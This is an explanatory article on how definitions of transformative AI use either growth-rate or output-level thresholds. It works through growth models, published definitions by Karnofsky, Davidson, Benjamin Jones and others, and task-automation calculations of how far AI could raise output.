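# Growth-Rate and Output-Level Thresholds for Defining Transformative AI

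## What is the difference between a growth rate and a level of output?

Transformative AI usually means artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody can check that comparison directly, so people who use the term mostly tie it to economic output. Under a *rate threshold*, AI counts as transformative once output grows fast enough, for instance ten times as fast as before. Under a *level threshold*, it counts once output (or consumption) is far enough above what it would otherwise have been, regardless of how long the increase took or how fast output grows afterward.

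The choice between a growth threshold and a level threshold matters because AI can meet one and miss the other. Suppose the world economy would otherwise grow 2% a year, and AI makes it ten times richer than it would have been, but takes a century to do so. Growth over the century averages about 4.4% a year, roughly double the old rate but far less than ten times it, so the AI fails the growth test. Now suppose instead that growth jumps to 30% for two years and then returns permanently to 2%. The AI passes the growth test, but output ends up only about 62% above its old path, a gain that ordinary growth would produce in about 25 years.

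Economic theory allows both cases and stranger ones. Trammell and Korinek (2020) surveyed economists' models in *Economic growth under transformative AI* and found outcomes ranging from slower growth to output that becomes infinite on a particular date.

### The terms

Real output is the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. The standard measure for one country is gross domestic product (GDP), and gross world product (GWP) is the total for all countries. Both depend on what statisticians manage to count. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines output as the figures statistical agencies would produce under conditions at least as good as those in today's rich countries, with new kinds of product included.

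Output per person is output divided by population. According to Sims (2024), in *Growth*, economists who talk of growth typically mean the average growth of real GDP per person over decades. Erdil and Besiroglu instead use total GWP and single years. These usages are easy to confuse, and the difference matters. If output per person grows 2% a year and population grows 1%, total output grows about 3%.

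Consumption is the part of output that people use up instead of investing. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and economists use it as their yardstick for technology. A common way to write the relation is

Y = A × K^β × L^(1−β)

where Y is output, K the stock of capital (machines, buildings, computers), L labour, A is TFP, and β is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Output can rise because each worker has more capital to work with, which Whelan (2021), in *The Solow Model*, calls capital deepening, or because A rises and the same people and machines turn out more.

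The *growth rate* is the percentage by which output rises from one year to the next, and the *level* is how much the economy produces in a given year. A handy rule for moving between them comes from Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*: divide the growth rate into 69 to get the number of years output takes to double. At 2% that is about 35 years. (The rule drifts at high speeds. At 30% it gives 2.3 years, where the right answer is 2.6.)

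A level threshold also needs something to compare the level with. The *baseline path* is the course output would have followed without the AI in question, and the *output multiple* is actual output divided by baseline output in the same year. A multiple of 3 means output is three times what it would have been without the AI, not three times what it is today. An economy that grows 2% a year without AI triples in about 55 years, but its multiple stays at 1 throughout.

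No one can observe the baseline once AI has arrived. The best one can do is extend the past trend, which has been unusually steady in the richest economies. Jones, in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, finds that US output per person grew by an average of 2.03% a year between 1870 and 2007 and did not stray far from that for long. But small differences in the estimated rate compound. Sims puts the US average at 1.8%, which after 60 years gives a baseline about 13% lower than Jones's figure does. That gap is tolerable if the threshold is 3 or 10 times the baseline, but not if it is 1.1 times. Jones also warns that there are reasons to doubt whether steady growth can continue indefinitely. If it can't, extending the trend would set the baseline too high.

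### Slope and height

On an ordinary chart, steady growth is a curve that bends upward, so the recent past always looks dramatic. A logarithmic scale removes this effect by giving equal distances to equal ratios. The step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 2 to 4, and steady growth appears as a straight line. The line's slope shows the growth rate, and its height shows the level. Trammell and Korinek draw two such charts in a later version of their survey. US output per person since 1820 lies close to a straight line, while the line for world output per person since 1500 steepens as one country after another industrialises.

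The same scale makes the relation between rates and levels exact. Write g for actual growth in a year, b for baseline growth in that year, and M for the output multiple at the end of the period. Then

ln M = the sum, over all the years, of [ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + b)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. For small rates each bracket is very nearly g − b, the year's excess growth. So the gain in level is the running total of all past excess growth. A threefold gain needs ln 3, or about 110 percentage points of excess in this logarithmic sense. An economy can collect them at 22 points a year for five years or at 2.2 points a year for fifty, and it ends at the same height. A rate threshold is a condition on a single term of this sum, and a level threshold is a condition on the total.

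If growth falls below its baseline rate after a boom, the excess turns negative, so the total shrinks and the multiple falls.

### Level effects and growth effects

Economists worked out a version of this distinction in an argument about saving, decades before anyone applied it to AI. Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar's growth theory, developed in the 1930s and 1940s, implied that a country with idle labour could double its growth rate by doubling the share of income it saved. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalls that he found this implausible, though he could no longer say exactly why.

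In the model Solow published in 1956, extra saving buys extra capital, which raises output. But each additional machine adds less than the last if the number of workers and the state of technology stay the same. A bigger stock of machines also takes more saving each year to replace what wears out and to equip new workers, and eventually this upkeep absorbs all the extra saving. Output per worker then grows at the rate of technological progress, as it did before. The economy grows faster for a while and ends up permanently richer, but its long-run growth rate doesn't change. With the production formula above and a capital share of one quarter, doubling the saving rate eventually makes output about 26% higher than it would otherwise have been.

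Lucas distinguished *growth effects* from *level effects*, terms that are still used. A growth effect changes the growth rate along an economy's long-run path, while a level effect raises or lowers the path without changing its slope. In his version of the model, long-run growth per person equals the rate of technical progress divided by labour's share of income. To fit US data for 1909–57, he set technical progress at 1.05% a year and labour's share at 0.75, which gives growth of 1.4% a year. The formula does not include people's patience, which affects their willingness to save, so a thrifty society grows no faster in the long run than an impatient one, though it ends up wealthier.

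Lucas thought that even sophisticated writers confused changes in the growth rate with changes in the level of output, as in discussions of trade. In the theory he was using, removing trade barriers causes a one-time increase in what a country can produce, though economists had credited it with several episodes of rapid growth. If a barrier reduces output by 5%, which he considered enormous, and the gain from removing it is spread over ten years, annual growth will be about half a percentage point higher during those years and then return to its earlier rate.

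Level effects are also slow, which makes them hard to tell from growth effects while they are under way. Someone watching only annual growth figures could remain unsure for two decades. Lucas's parameters imply that the economy closes half of any gap to its long-run path in about eleven years, so a quarter of the gain is still to come after 22 years.

The classification also depends on the model. Lucas regarded the evidence linking open trade to fast growth as a paradox for the theory he had just laid out. Later in the same lectures, he considered education, whose effect on growth depends on one exponent in an equation. If a year of study adds proportionally less the more people already know, schooling cannot sustain growth by itself. But if a year always adds the same percentage to their skills, schooling can sustain growth, and a society that devotes more time to study grows permanently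 faster.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), economists at and around the US Federal Reserve, have since applied this distinction to AI in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*. Their example of a level effect is the light bulb. Productivity growth rose while people were installing bulbs and faded once the market was full, leaving output per hour higher but growing no faster. They contrast this with general-purpose technologies and with inventions that improve research itself, such as the microscope, whose effects on growth last longer. They conclude that generative AI has features of both of these longer-lasting kinds. Their forecast is still partly about a level, because they expect AI to raise productivity and say that its contribution to growth will depend on how fast the economy reaches the higher level.

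### The symbols in Trammell and Korinek's table

Trammell and Korinek close their survey with a table of 25 scenarios, each with a symbol for what AI does to output in the long run. In the two versions from 2023 the symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | What AI does to output in the long run | On a logarithmic chart | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| = | Changes neither level nor growth rate | The same line | 2 |
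| + | Shifts the path up, growth rate unchanged | A parallel line, higher | 1 |
| – | Shifts the path down, growth rate unchanged | A parallel line, lower | 1 |
| ++ | Raises the growth rate | A steeper line | 11 |
| – – | Lowers the growth rate | A flatter line | 1 |
| I | Makes the growth rate rise without limit | A curve that keeps steepening | 5 |
| II | Makes output infinite at a finite date | A curve that turns vertical | 4 |

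Simple assumptions can produce Type II growth. If technology doubles in ten years, and its growth rate doubles whenever technology does, the next doubling takes five years, the one after that takes two and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into the first twenty years. Trammell and Korinek say that this is physically impossible, as is endless exponential growth. They use the math to describe a path that an economy might follow for some time, until land, energy or something else runs short.

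Only one of the 25 scenarios is marked with a plain "+". In it, machines replace workers well in making goods but poorly in making more machines. This count does not measure likelihood. The survey covers long-run effects and deliberately leaves out the transition, so it was not designed to catalogue a large jump that takes a decade and then stops.

The symbols also don't indicate the size of a change. Permanently raising growth from 2% to 2.1% is a "++", while making the world fifty times richer without permanently raising growth is a "+".

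Trammell and Korinek replaced the table in their September 2025 revision, so anyone quoting it should give its date. In the new table, "+" means a higher long-run growth rate, which was previously marked "++". The new letter D marks double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows at a steady percentage, and H marks hyperbolic growth, formerly Type II. A pure level shift no longer has a symbol.

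### Three economies over 60 years

Suppose three economies each start with an output of 1. Economy A follows the baseline and grows 2% a year. In economy B, AI triples output relative to the baseline over five years, which requires growth of about 27% a year, and growth then returns to 2%. In economy C, growth rises to 4% a year at the start and stays there. In the older notation, B is a "+" and C is a "++".

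| Year | Output of A | Output of B | Output of C | Multiple of B | Multiple of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 60 | 3.3 | 9.8 | 10.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

C grows just under two points a year faster than B, so it takes about 57 years for that difference to add up to 110 points and C to overtake B. B's people have had far more to live on during those years. C's cumulative output since the start does not exceed B's until about year 82.

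With a rate threshold of 20% a year, ten times the old rate, B passes and C never does, although C eventually becomes richer than B by an arbitrarily large margin. Both fail at 30%, Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth. With a level threshold of 3, B passes in year 5 and C in year 57. With a level threshold of 10, B never reaches it, while C does after about 119 years.

How long B stays ahead depends heavily on the size of C's growth effect. If C's growth rate had risen to 3% instead of 4%, C would have needed about 113 years to catch up. At 6%, it would have needed about 29 years. At 20%, a lasting tenfold increase in the growth rate, C would have passed B during the seventh year.

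## Which definitions of transformative AI set a rate, and which set a level?

Nearly all published definitions that quantify the economic effect of transformative AI use a rate. They differ over which rate matters (growth of world output, growth of productivity, or progress in a single field of research) and how much it must rise. The definition most writers start from gives no number, and its wording fits a level threshold about as well as a rate threshold. Other definitions describe what machines can do and treat the economic effect as a consequence.

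### A transition like the Industrial Revolution

The usual starting point is Karnofsky's (2016) essay *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky wanted to know which developments might affect the most people most deeply. He began with the largest changes in history and picked two, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. His first definition of transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, either of them.

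He does not specify in what respect it must be comparable. He writes that both revolutions brought "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization", which suggests a level, since people's lives changed and stayed changed. He also writes that AI able to outperform people in many jobs would transform the economy "fundamentally (and possibly quickly)", so speed seems to be optional. But one of his examples is AI that speeds up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is a change in a rate. His first definition doesn't establish whether a one-time tripling of output or a lasting rise in growth from 2% to 4% would qualify.

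He knew that it left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives a transition on the required scale.
- It can drive such a transition itself, as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons might.
- It can perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, for about what it costs to employ people.

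The wage test's numerical threshold measures capability, so an AI could pass before anyone put it to work. Passing also wouldn't imply much about output, since replacing a worker with a machine that costs the same saves nothing. Any gain in output would have to come from running far more machines than there are workers, or from the superhuman abilities that Karnofsky expected such systems to have in some areas.

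Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came to the definition without knowing the organisation's work misunderstood the scale of change it meant. He partly blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. To show the intended scale, he used a chart of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution is much larger than the effect of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The measures describe people's condition at each date, so he was mostly comparing how far conditions moved, and he set no minimum speed.

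In a footnote, he distinguishes between when a transformation becomes more or less inevitable and when it happens. He suggests that by 1810 the eventual impact of the Industrial Revolution may have been essentially guaranteed, even if most of it still lay ahead. If AI works the same way, people could be committed to a transformation well before output passes a growth-rate or level threshold.

According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019), some writers use "transformative AI" for AI that causes change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others reserve it for something more drastic. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, responds to this kind of confusion by defining three grades of transformative AI, ordered by how much society changes.

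*The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, attributes to Karnofsky the further idea that the transition would take much less time than the earlier revolutions did. His definition contains no such condition. This small addition makes speed, as well as size, part of the comparison.

### World output growing 30% a year

Davidson (2021) gave the best-known number in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defining explosive growth as GWP growth of more than 30% a year and asking how likely it was by 2100. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson explains where both the tenfold and 30% figures come from. The world economy has grown about 3% a year since 1900, and ten times that is 30%, enough to double it every two to three years.

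Strictly speaking, this defines explosive growth, not transformative AI. But Davidson was writing to help his employer, Open Philanthropy, work out when transformative AI might arrive. In the full report, he quotes his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who had already defined the term as AI that drives GWP to grow at roughly 20–30% a year. By 2024, Brynjolfsson and colleagues were listing 30% growth among the proposed markers of transformative AI, citing Davidson's work. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) still defines explosive growth as growth above 30% a year.

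Cotra's range differs from Davidson's threshold more than it first appears, because it includes growth of 20%, which is less than seven times the historical 3%. Economy B in the earlier example, with five years of 27% growth, is well inside Cotra's range but falls short of Davidson's threshold.

Erdil and Besiroglu state the 30% test differently. On their definition, growth is explosive in any year when GWP exceeds 130% of its highest value in all previous years. In symbols, with Y for GWP and t for the year, the condition is

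Y(t) > 1.3 × the largest earlier value of Y

If output has never fallen, its largest earlier value is last year's, so the 130% rule only requires growth above 30%. After a crash, the rule is stricter than a plain 30% growth threshold. Suppose a disaster cuts GWP from 100 to 60, and it then recovers to 80 and 105 in the next two years. Growth is 33% in the first year and 31% in the second, so both years pass the 30% threshold. Neither passes the 130% rule, which requires output above 130. Erdil and Besiroglu chose the rule partly to exclude quick recoveries like this.

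So the 130% rule is a rate threshold with a level condition built in. The level condition compares output with the economy's own past peak rather than with its baseline path. If AI raised annual growth from 2% to 10%, output after about thirty years would be ten times what it would otherwise have been. The economy would still never have come close to meeting the rule, because each year's output becomes the new peak. A single year above 130% of the past peak is enough to meet the rule, even if output stagnates or collapses the year after.

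### Faster research and faster productivity growth

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, keeps the factor of ten but drops world output as the measure. (He is not the Jones of *The Facts of Economic Growth*.) He interprets existing definitions as being about a large increase in growth rates, and he puts the Industrial Revolution's increase at 10 to 20 times the growth rate before 1700. He defines transformative AI as AI that achieves a tenfold increase in the rate of progress at some outcome, which can be as narrow as a drug for one cancer or as broad as longevity or economy-wide TFP. By this definition, AI could be transformative for software design but not for particle physics, and it could be transformative in several fields without raising GDP growth anywhere near tenfold.

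This is a nearly pure rate threshold. Jones's calculations hold the outcome at its present value and measure how much faster it begins to improve. The level it eventually reaches is not part of the test, although he expects early gains to exceed later ones for outcomes such as GDP per person.

He also uses his model to estimate what abilities AI would need to reach the tenfold rate. He treats research as a set of tasks in which slow ones hold up the rest, and he bases the size of this effect on estimates for a typical scientific field. He assumes that people now perform half of all research tasks and that machines account for a third of research spending. On these assumptions, a tenfold speedup is impossible until AI takes over roughly half of the tasks people still do, however well it does them. If AI does 60% of those tasks, the machines must be on average about 100 times as productive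 as today's research machines. At 80%, about ten times is enough. Even a datacentre holding millions of artificial geniuses could not produce a tenfold speedup in a field where more than half of the tasks people now do must be done outside a computer.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a lower threshold. According to the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it defines transformative AI as AI that increases TFP growth by at least three to five times its historical average. The definition allows for different causes: AI might produce radically new goods, make thinking cheap relative to everything else, or lead to new forms of organisation.

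The wording is a little loose, since a minimum of "three to five" leaves cases between three and five undecided, and "by" probably means "to". The comparison with a historical average suggests that the definition refers to growth over several years and that a single exceptional year would not be enough.

This test is still much easier to meet than 30% growth. Lucas put technical progress in the United States at 1.05% a year for 1909–57, and three to five times that is about 3.2–5.3%. By his formula, output per person would then grow 4.2–7% a year, up from 1.4%. An economy growing at those rates for a century would never approach 30% growth, but it would end up roughly 15 to 200 times richer than on its baseline path.

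Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal also edited the volume for which Benjamin Jones wrote his paper, and Jones notes that they too suggested the factor of ten to him. If the chosen outcome is economy-wide TFP, his definition and theirs set different thresholds for the same quantity.

The consulting firm Accenture used "transformative" more loosely, for an even smaller increase in growth. In 2016 it forecast "a transformative effect on growth" in its most radical scenario. Trammell and Korinek point out that this meant growth rates in developed countries would double in the years up to 2035.

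### Definitions by what machines can do

People described advanced AI by its role in production before the term "transformative AI" existed. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 about machines that could substitute for any human function in an organisation, and discussed them in purely economic terms.

Trammell and Korinek have moved towards this kind of definition. In the October 2023 version of their paper, they called AI potentially transformative because it might break one or both of two long-standing regularities in industrial economies: steady growth in output per person and a steady share of income going to labour. AI that drove labour's share towards zero would therefore have qualified even if it left growth unchanged. Read literally, the definition also covered AI that permanently slowed growth.

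In the September 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek define transformative AI more narrowly, as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. Capital can't do this today because, as Solow explained, adding machines alone raises output by less and less. In their model, the substitution parameter between capital and labour is currently zero or below. If AI can do the workers' part, machines can build and run more machines, and output can keep growing through capital accumulation alone.

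In their 2026 survey in the *Annual Review of Economics*, Trammell and Korinek define transformative AI without setting a minimum growth rate. In the simplest case, machines replace workers perfectly, and growth then depends on how much output people reinvest and how quickly machines can reproduce themselves. Suppose people reinvest 20% of output and nothing wears out. If the existing machines could build half their own number in a year by doing nothing else, the economy ends up growing 10% a year. If they could build one and a half times their own number, it ends up growing 30% a year. Both economies have transformative AI by this definition, although the slower one falls far below the usual rate threshold. Trammell and Korinek argue that a radical acceleration follows under almost any standard assumptions, but they treat it as a result to derive, not as a threshold in the definition.

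*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) requires greater machine capability. It defines transformative AI as AI that allows unaided machines to perform every economically valuable task better than humans and so, "if implemented", to automate human labour completely. The "if implemented" condition means AI can meet this definition before it has changed output at all.

Growiec and Prettner's definition doesn't match Karnofsky's very well, although they quote his sentence about the agricultural and industrial revolutions as if it did. Karnofsky meant his term to be mostly less demanding than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with human-level ability across cognitive tasks. A system with superhuman skill in a few important areas could count. Growiec and Prettner set their bar somewhat above AGI, since they also require wide economic applicability. An AI that could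 only do science might meet Karnofsky's definition but could not meet theirs.

Their definition doesn't guarantee explosive growth either. They expect growth after full automation to rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, which has historically been 20–30% a year. That would fit Cotra's range but might fall just short of Davidson's threshold. They also list forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, ranging from 2027 to 2047. One, for 2040, comes from Cotra's modelling, although her draft report defined the term by growth and they define it by capability.

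*Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes capability more loosely. The editors had asked contributors to the volume, which includes Benjamin Jones's paper, to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, meaning millions of systems that match or surpass the world's brightest people in virtually all cognitive fields and work 10 to 100 times as fast. This description includes no figure for output or productivity, so the same three economists have at different times described transformative AI by a productivity multiple, a tenfold speedup and a list of abilities.

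| Definition | What it measures | How large a change | Must it last? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, first | Likeness to the agricultural or industrial revolution | No number | Probably | Fits either |
| Karnofsky, second | Abilities of AI, or a transition it drives | On one of three routes, most jobs or over half of world wages | Not stated | Mostly capability |
| Cotra | GWP growth | About 20–30% a year | Not stated | Rate |
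| Davidson (explosive growth) | GWP growth | Above 30% a year | Not stated | Rate |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (explosive growth) | GWP against its previous peak | Above 130% | No, one year is enough | Rate, with a level condition |
| Benjamin Jones | Progress at any chosen outcome | Tenfold | No | Rate |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025 | TFP growth | At least 3–5 times the historical average | Probably | Rate |
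| Trammell and Korinek, 2023 | Growth per person and labour's share of income | A break in either pattern | Yes | Rate or income share |
| Trammell and Korinek, 2025 | How well capital replaces labour | Enough to drive growth alone | Yes | Mechanism |
| Growiec and Prettner | Abilities of machines | Every valuable task, better than humans | Not stated | Capability |

### Where are the level thresholds?

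None of these definitions sets an output multiple, and neither do the proposals by other people collected in the 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Apart from 30% growth, those proposals mostly concern abilities. The investor Vinod Khosla suggested AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs, and another proposal is AI that can do anything a remote worker can. Mustafa Suleyman, an AI entrepreneur, suggested a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months, which is a tenfold increase in one investor's stake, not in economic output.

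Brynjolfsson and colleagues see a problem with counting tasks, because the list of tasks changes. Machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the work people did in 1800. Karnofsky's wage test fixes the list at the tasks of 2016, but slow, undramatic progress in AI could eventually meet the test. The draft doesn't choose among the proposals. Its authors doubt that any one indicator has a threshold that sharply separates transformative AI from other AI, and prefer to watch many indicators at once.

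Claims about levels are common in forecasting. Potlogea and Ho begin with the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will raise the level of US GDP by less than 2% over ten years, and they contrast it with predictions of growth rates above 30% a year. But no definition in common use sets a threshold for a gain in level, for example by calling AI transformative once consumption reaches three times its baseline path.

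A test that required decades of ordinary progress within a few years would set both a rate and a level. Fifty years of growth at 2% a year multiplies output by 2.7. An economy that did this in five years would grow about 22% a year and finish at 2.4 times its baseline path. Benjamin Jones's tenfold speedup, applied to GDP growth of 2% for five years, would bring output to nearly 2.3 times baseline, so his definition would be roughly the same test if it required the speedup to last five years. Without the five-year limit, the test would set only a level of 2.4 times baseline, which an economy could also reach by growing 3% a year instead of 2% for about ninety years.

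## How could AI raise output greatly and leave long-run growth unchanged?

AI raises output without changing long-run growth whenever it improves an economy once rather than every year. The improvement could be a better way of running firms, the automation of a fixed set of tasks, or a jump in research productivity. All three produce level effects because they leave the forces behind long-run growth unchanged. The size of the increase in output is much less settled. Economists using nearly the same model have published one example in which output rises by 2% and another in which it rises by a factor of 100.

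### A single rise in productivity

The simplest case uses only the production formula from earlier, Y = A × K^β × L^(1−β), with a capital share β of one third. Suppose AI lets every firm produce 10% more with the workers and machines it already has, and then never improves again. TFP rises 10%, so output immediately rises 10%.

Saving then adds to the gain. People who save a constant share of their income save 10% more when they earn 10% more, so the capital stock starts to grow faster than it otherwise would. The extra capital raises output, and people save part of that increase too. But a 1% rise in capital raises output by only a third of 1%, so each round of gains is a third the size of the one before. The rounds add up to roughly 10% × (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …), or 15%.

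The exact figure takes one more step. In the long run, capital ends up higher by the same proportion as output, because saving is a fixed share of output and the upkeep of capital is a fixed share of capital. Write m for the TFP multiple and M for the output multiple. Then

M = m × M^β, so M = m^(1/(1−β))

With β at one third, the exponent is 1.5, and 1.1^1.5 is about 1.154. Once capital has caught up, output is about 15% higher than it would have been and grows at its old rate.

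Lucas's formula for long-run growth also contains the factor 1/(1−β), where 1−β is labour's share of income. Trammell and Korinek's 2025 revision gets a result of the same form for an economy in which land is the scarce input. Capital therefore multiplies the effect of any change in TFP by 1.5, whether the change is in its level or its growth rate. But if AI raises the level of TFP once and doesn't change its growth rate, long-run output growth doesn't change either.

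Large gains in output by this route require very large gains in TFP. To triple output, AI would have to multiply TFP by 3^(2/3), or about 2.1. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts TFP growth in the US private business sector at 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. At that pace, TFP would take about 61 years to grow by a factor of 2.1.

AI would raise output much less if it improved only machines, rather than making workers and machines together more productive. Trammell and Korinek explain why in the 2023 version of their survey, using the substitution parameter ρ. When ρ is below 0, as most estimates suggest for capital and labour, plenty of one can't make up for scarcity of the other. As machines improve, output approaches a ceiling set by the amount of work people can do. If ρ is −1 and labour earns two thirds of income, that ceiling is only 1.5 times current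 output, even with infinitely productive machines. To raise output further, AI has to take over some of the work people do.

### Automating nine tasks in ten

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much output could rise if AI took over most but not all tasks. In a simple case of their model, with ten equally important tasks and ρ = −1, output is the harmonic mean of the ten task inputs, which is one divided by the average of the inputs' reciprocals.

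At the start, each of the ten tasks gets one unit of input. The average of one divided by each task's input is therefore 1, and output, which is one divided by that average, is also 1. AI then supplies unlimited amounts of nine tasks. For those nine, one divided by the input becomes zero, so the average falls to a tenth and output rises to 10.

The people and equipment that used to do the nine tasks are now free. If they all move to the tenth task, it gets ten units of input instead of one. Its term falls from 1 to 0.1, the average falls to 0.01, and output rises to 100. AI's unlimited output on the nine tasks raises total output tenfold, and moving the freed people and equipment to the tenth task raises it tenfold again, for a hundredfold gain.

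For the general case, let f be the share of tasks that AI cannot cheaply automate, and I the total stock of inputs. Before automation, the best plan is to spread the inputs evenly, which gives Y = A × I. After automation, each remaining task gets I/f, and the automated tasks contribute nothing to the sum inside the brackets:

Y = A × [f × (I/f)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = A × I × f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

The output multiple is therefore f^((1−ρ)/ρ). This is the product of f^(1/ρ), the gain from abundance in the automated tasks, and 1/f, the gain from moving the freed inputs to the remaining tasks. With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1, each factor is 10, so output rises 100-fold.

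| Share of tasks not automated (f) | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 | ρ = −2 | No substitution at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 32 | 10 |

The last column shows the limit as ρ falls toward negative infinity, where output depends entirely on the scarcest task. Even then, automating 90% of tasks raises output tenfold, because everyone can move to the remaining 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu write that values of ρ below about −2 would block massive increases in output, which is hard to reconcile with their formula unless f is fairly large. The share of tasks left to people matters more than how severe the bottleneck is, at least if people can move freely between tasks.

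Growth returns to normal afterwards because output is still A × I times a constant, so it grows only as fast as technology and the stock of inputs do. If f kept shrinking, each reduction would add another level effect, and growth could stay high for as long as that continued. Growth might even end up below its old rate. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which machines never learn 5% of tasks, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, an assumed 0.5% a year.

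Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument weaker than their others for explosive growth. One of their three reasons for caution is that AI's output isn't unlimited. Treating it as unlimited does little harm when bottlenecks are severe, but the approximation breaks down when they are mild. Erdil and Besiroglu take −1.2 to −0.14 as a plausible range for ρ, based on estimates of how well capital replaces labour in the United States. At −0.14, with f = 0.1, the formula gives a gain of about 140 million times.

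A finite supply of AI lowers these multiples even at ρ = −1. If AI adds nine times the economy's existing inputs, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. With f = 0.1, the multiple is about 55 if AI adds 100 times the existing inputs and 93 if it adds 1,000 times. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. They expected more and better chips to raise this limit.

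They also admit that nobody has good information about f. In practice, it would include any task where running an AI with human-level skill costs as much as employing a person, and they see no obvious reason in the argument why that should be less than 25% of tasks. At 25%, the hundredfold gain becomes sixteenfold. Finally, they worry that the gain could arrive too slowly to produce explosive growth at any point, though it would be just as large.

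The factor of 1/f also relies on the assumption that inputs are interchangeable. In the model, inputs once used for accounting can do nursing or roofing just as well. Some of this movement would happen, because people retrain and, over a generation, choose different careers. But the blog Conversable Economist (2026) points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Where the bottleneck is something people can't supply, most of this second factor disappears.

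### Unlimited software and a gain of 2%

Charles Jones, Tonetti's co-author, uses the same kind of model to argue that automation can have surprisingly little effect. Software is about 2% of GDP, and in his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he says that having infinite software today would make us just 2% richer.

The reasoning is short. With ρ = −1, output equals one divided by a sum that has a term for each kind of task, and each task's share of the sum equals its share of total spending. Unlimited software removes the software term, which leaves 98% of the sum. One divided by 0.98 is 1.02. Jones and Tonetti give the general version. If the newly unlimited tasks account for a share s of spending, and nothing else changes, the output multiple is

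(1 − s)^(1/ρ)

This is the same as the first factor in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, with 1 − s in place of f. It leaves out their second factor, the gain from moving freed inputs to other work. In Charles Jones's example, the people who used to write software do not move to other work.

With ρ held at −1, the effect of each difference is easy to see:

| Share of spending on the automated tasks | Output multiple if freed inputs stay idle | Output multiple if they move |
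|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |

Charles Jones's result is at the top left of the table, and Erdil and Besiroglu's is at the bottom right. Most of the difference comes from how much of the economy AI takes over. Letting the freed inputs move to other work would only raise the gain from software from 2% to 4%, because so few people work in software. When AI automates 90% of the economy, the same assumption makes a tenfold difference. Benjamin Jones independently gets the middle figure in the right column from a model of research in which laboratories can redirect their budgets. In his model, if the machines that now account for a third of research spending became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast.

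Jones and Tonetti also consider a broader case, in which AI does half of all paid work, roughly all cognitive work, with infinite productivity. This work accounts for about a third of GDP. They report an output gain of 18%, although their formula gives closer to 19%, which is the figure Conversable Economist quotes from Charles Jones's published essay. The gain is far below the 50% in the table because they assume more severe bottlenecks, with ρ at about −2.3. If all the freed inputs could move to other tasks, the gain would be about 78%.

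Jones and Tonetti have a good reason for choosing such a low ρ. Most estimates, including those that Erdil and Besiroglu rely on, measure how easily firms replace labour with capital. Some of that replacement consists of machines taking over whole tasks, so the estimates overstate how flexible the economy is when the division of tasks is fixed. Substitution between tasks should therefore be harder than they suggest. Jones and Tonetti also cite evidence from computers. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but the share of US business income paid to the owners of computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%, as one would expect if abundant computing can't make up for scarcity elsewhere.

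But the severity of bottlenecks doesn't explain why the two headline results differ. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula still gives a 27-fold gain when it uses Jones and Tonetti's value of ρ and 10% of tasks remain unautomated.

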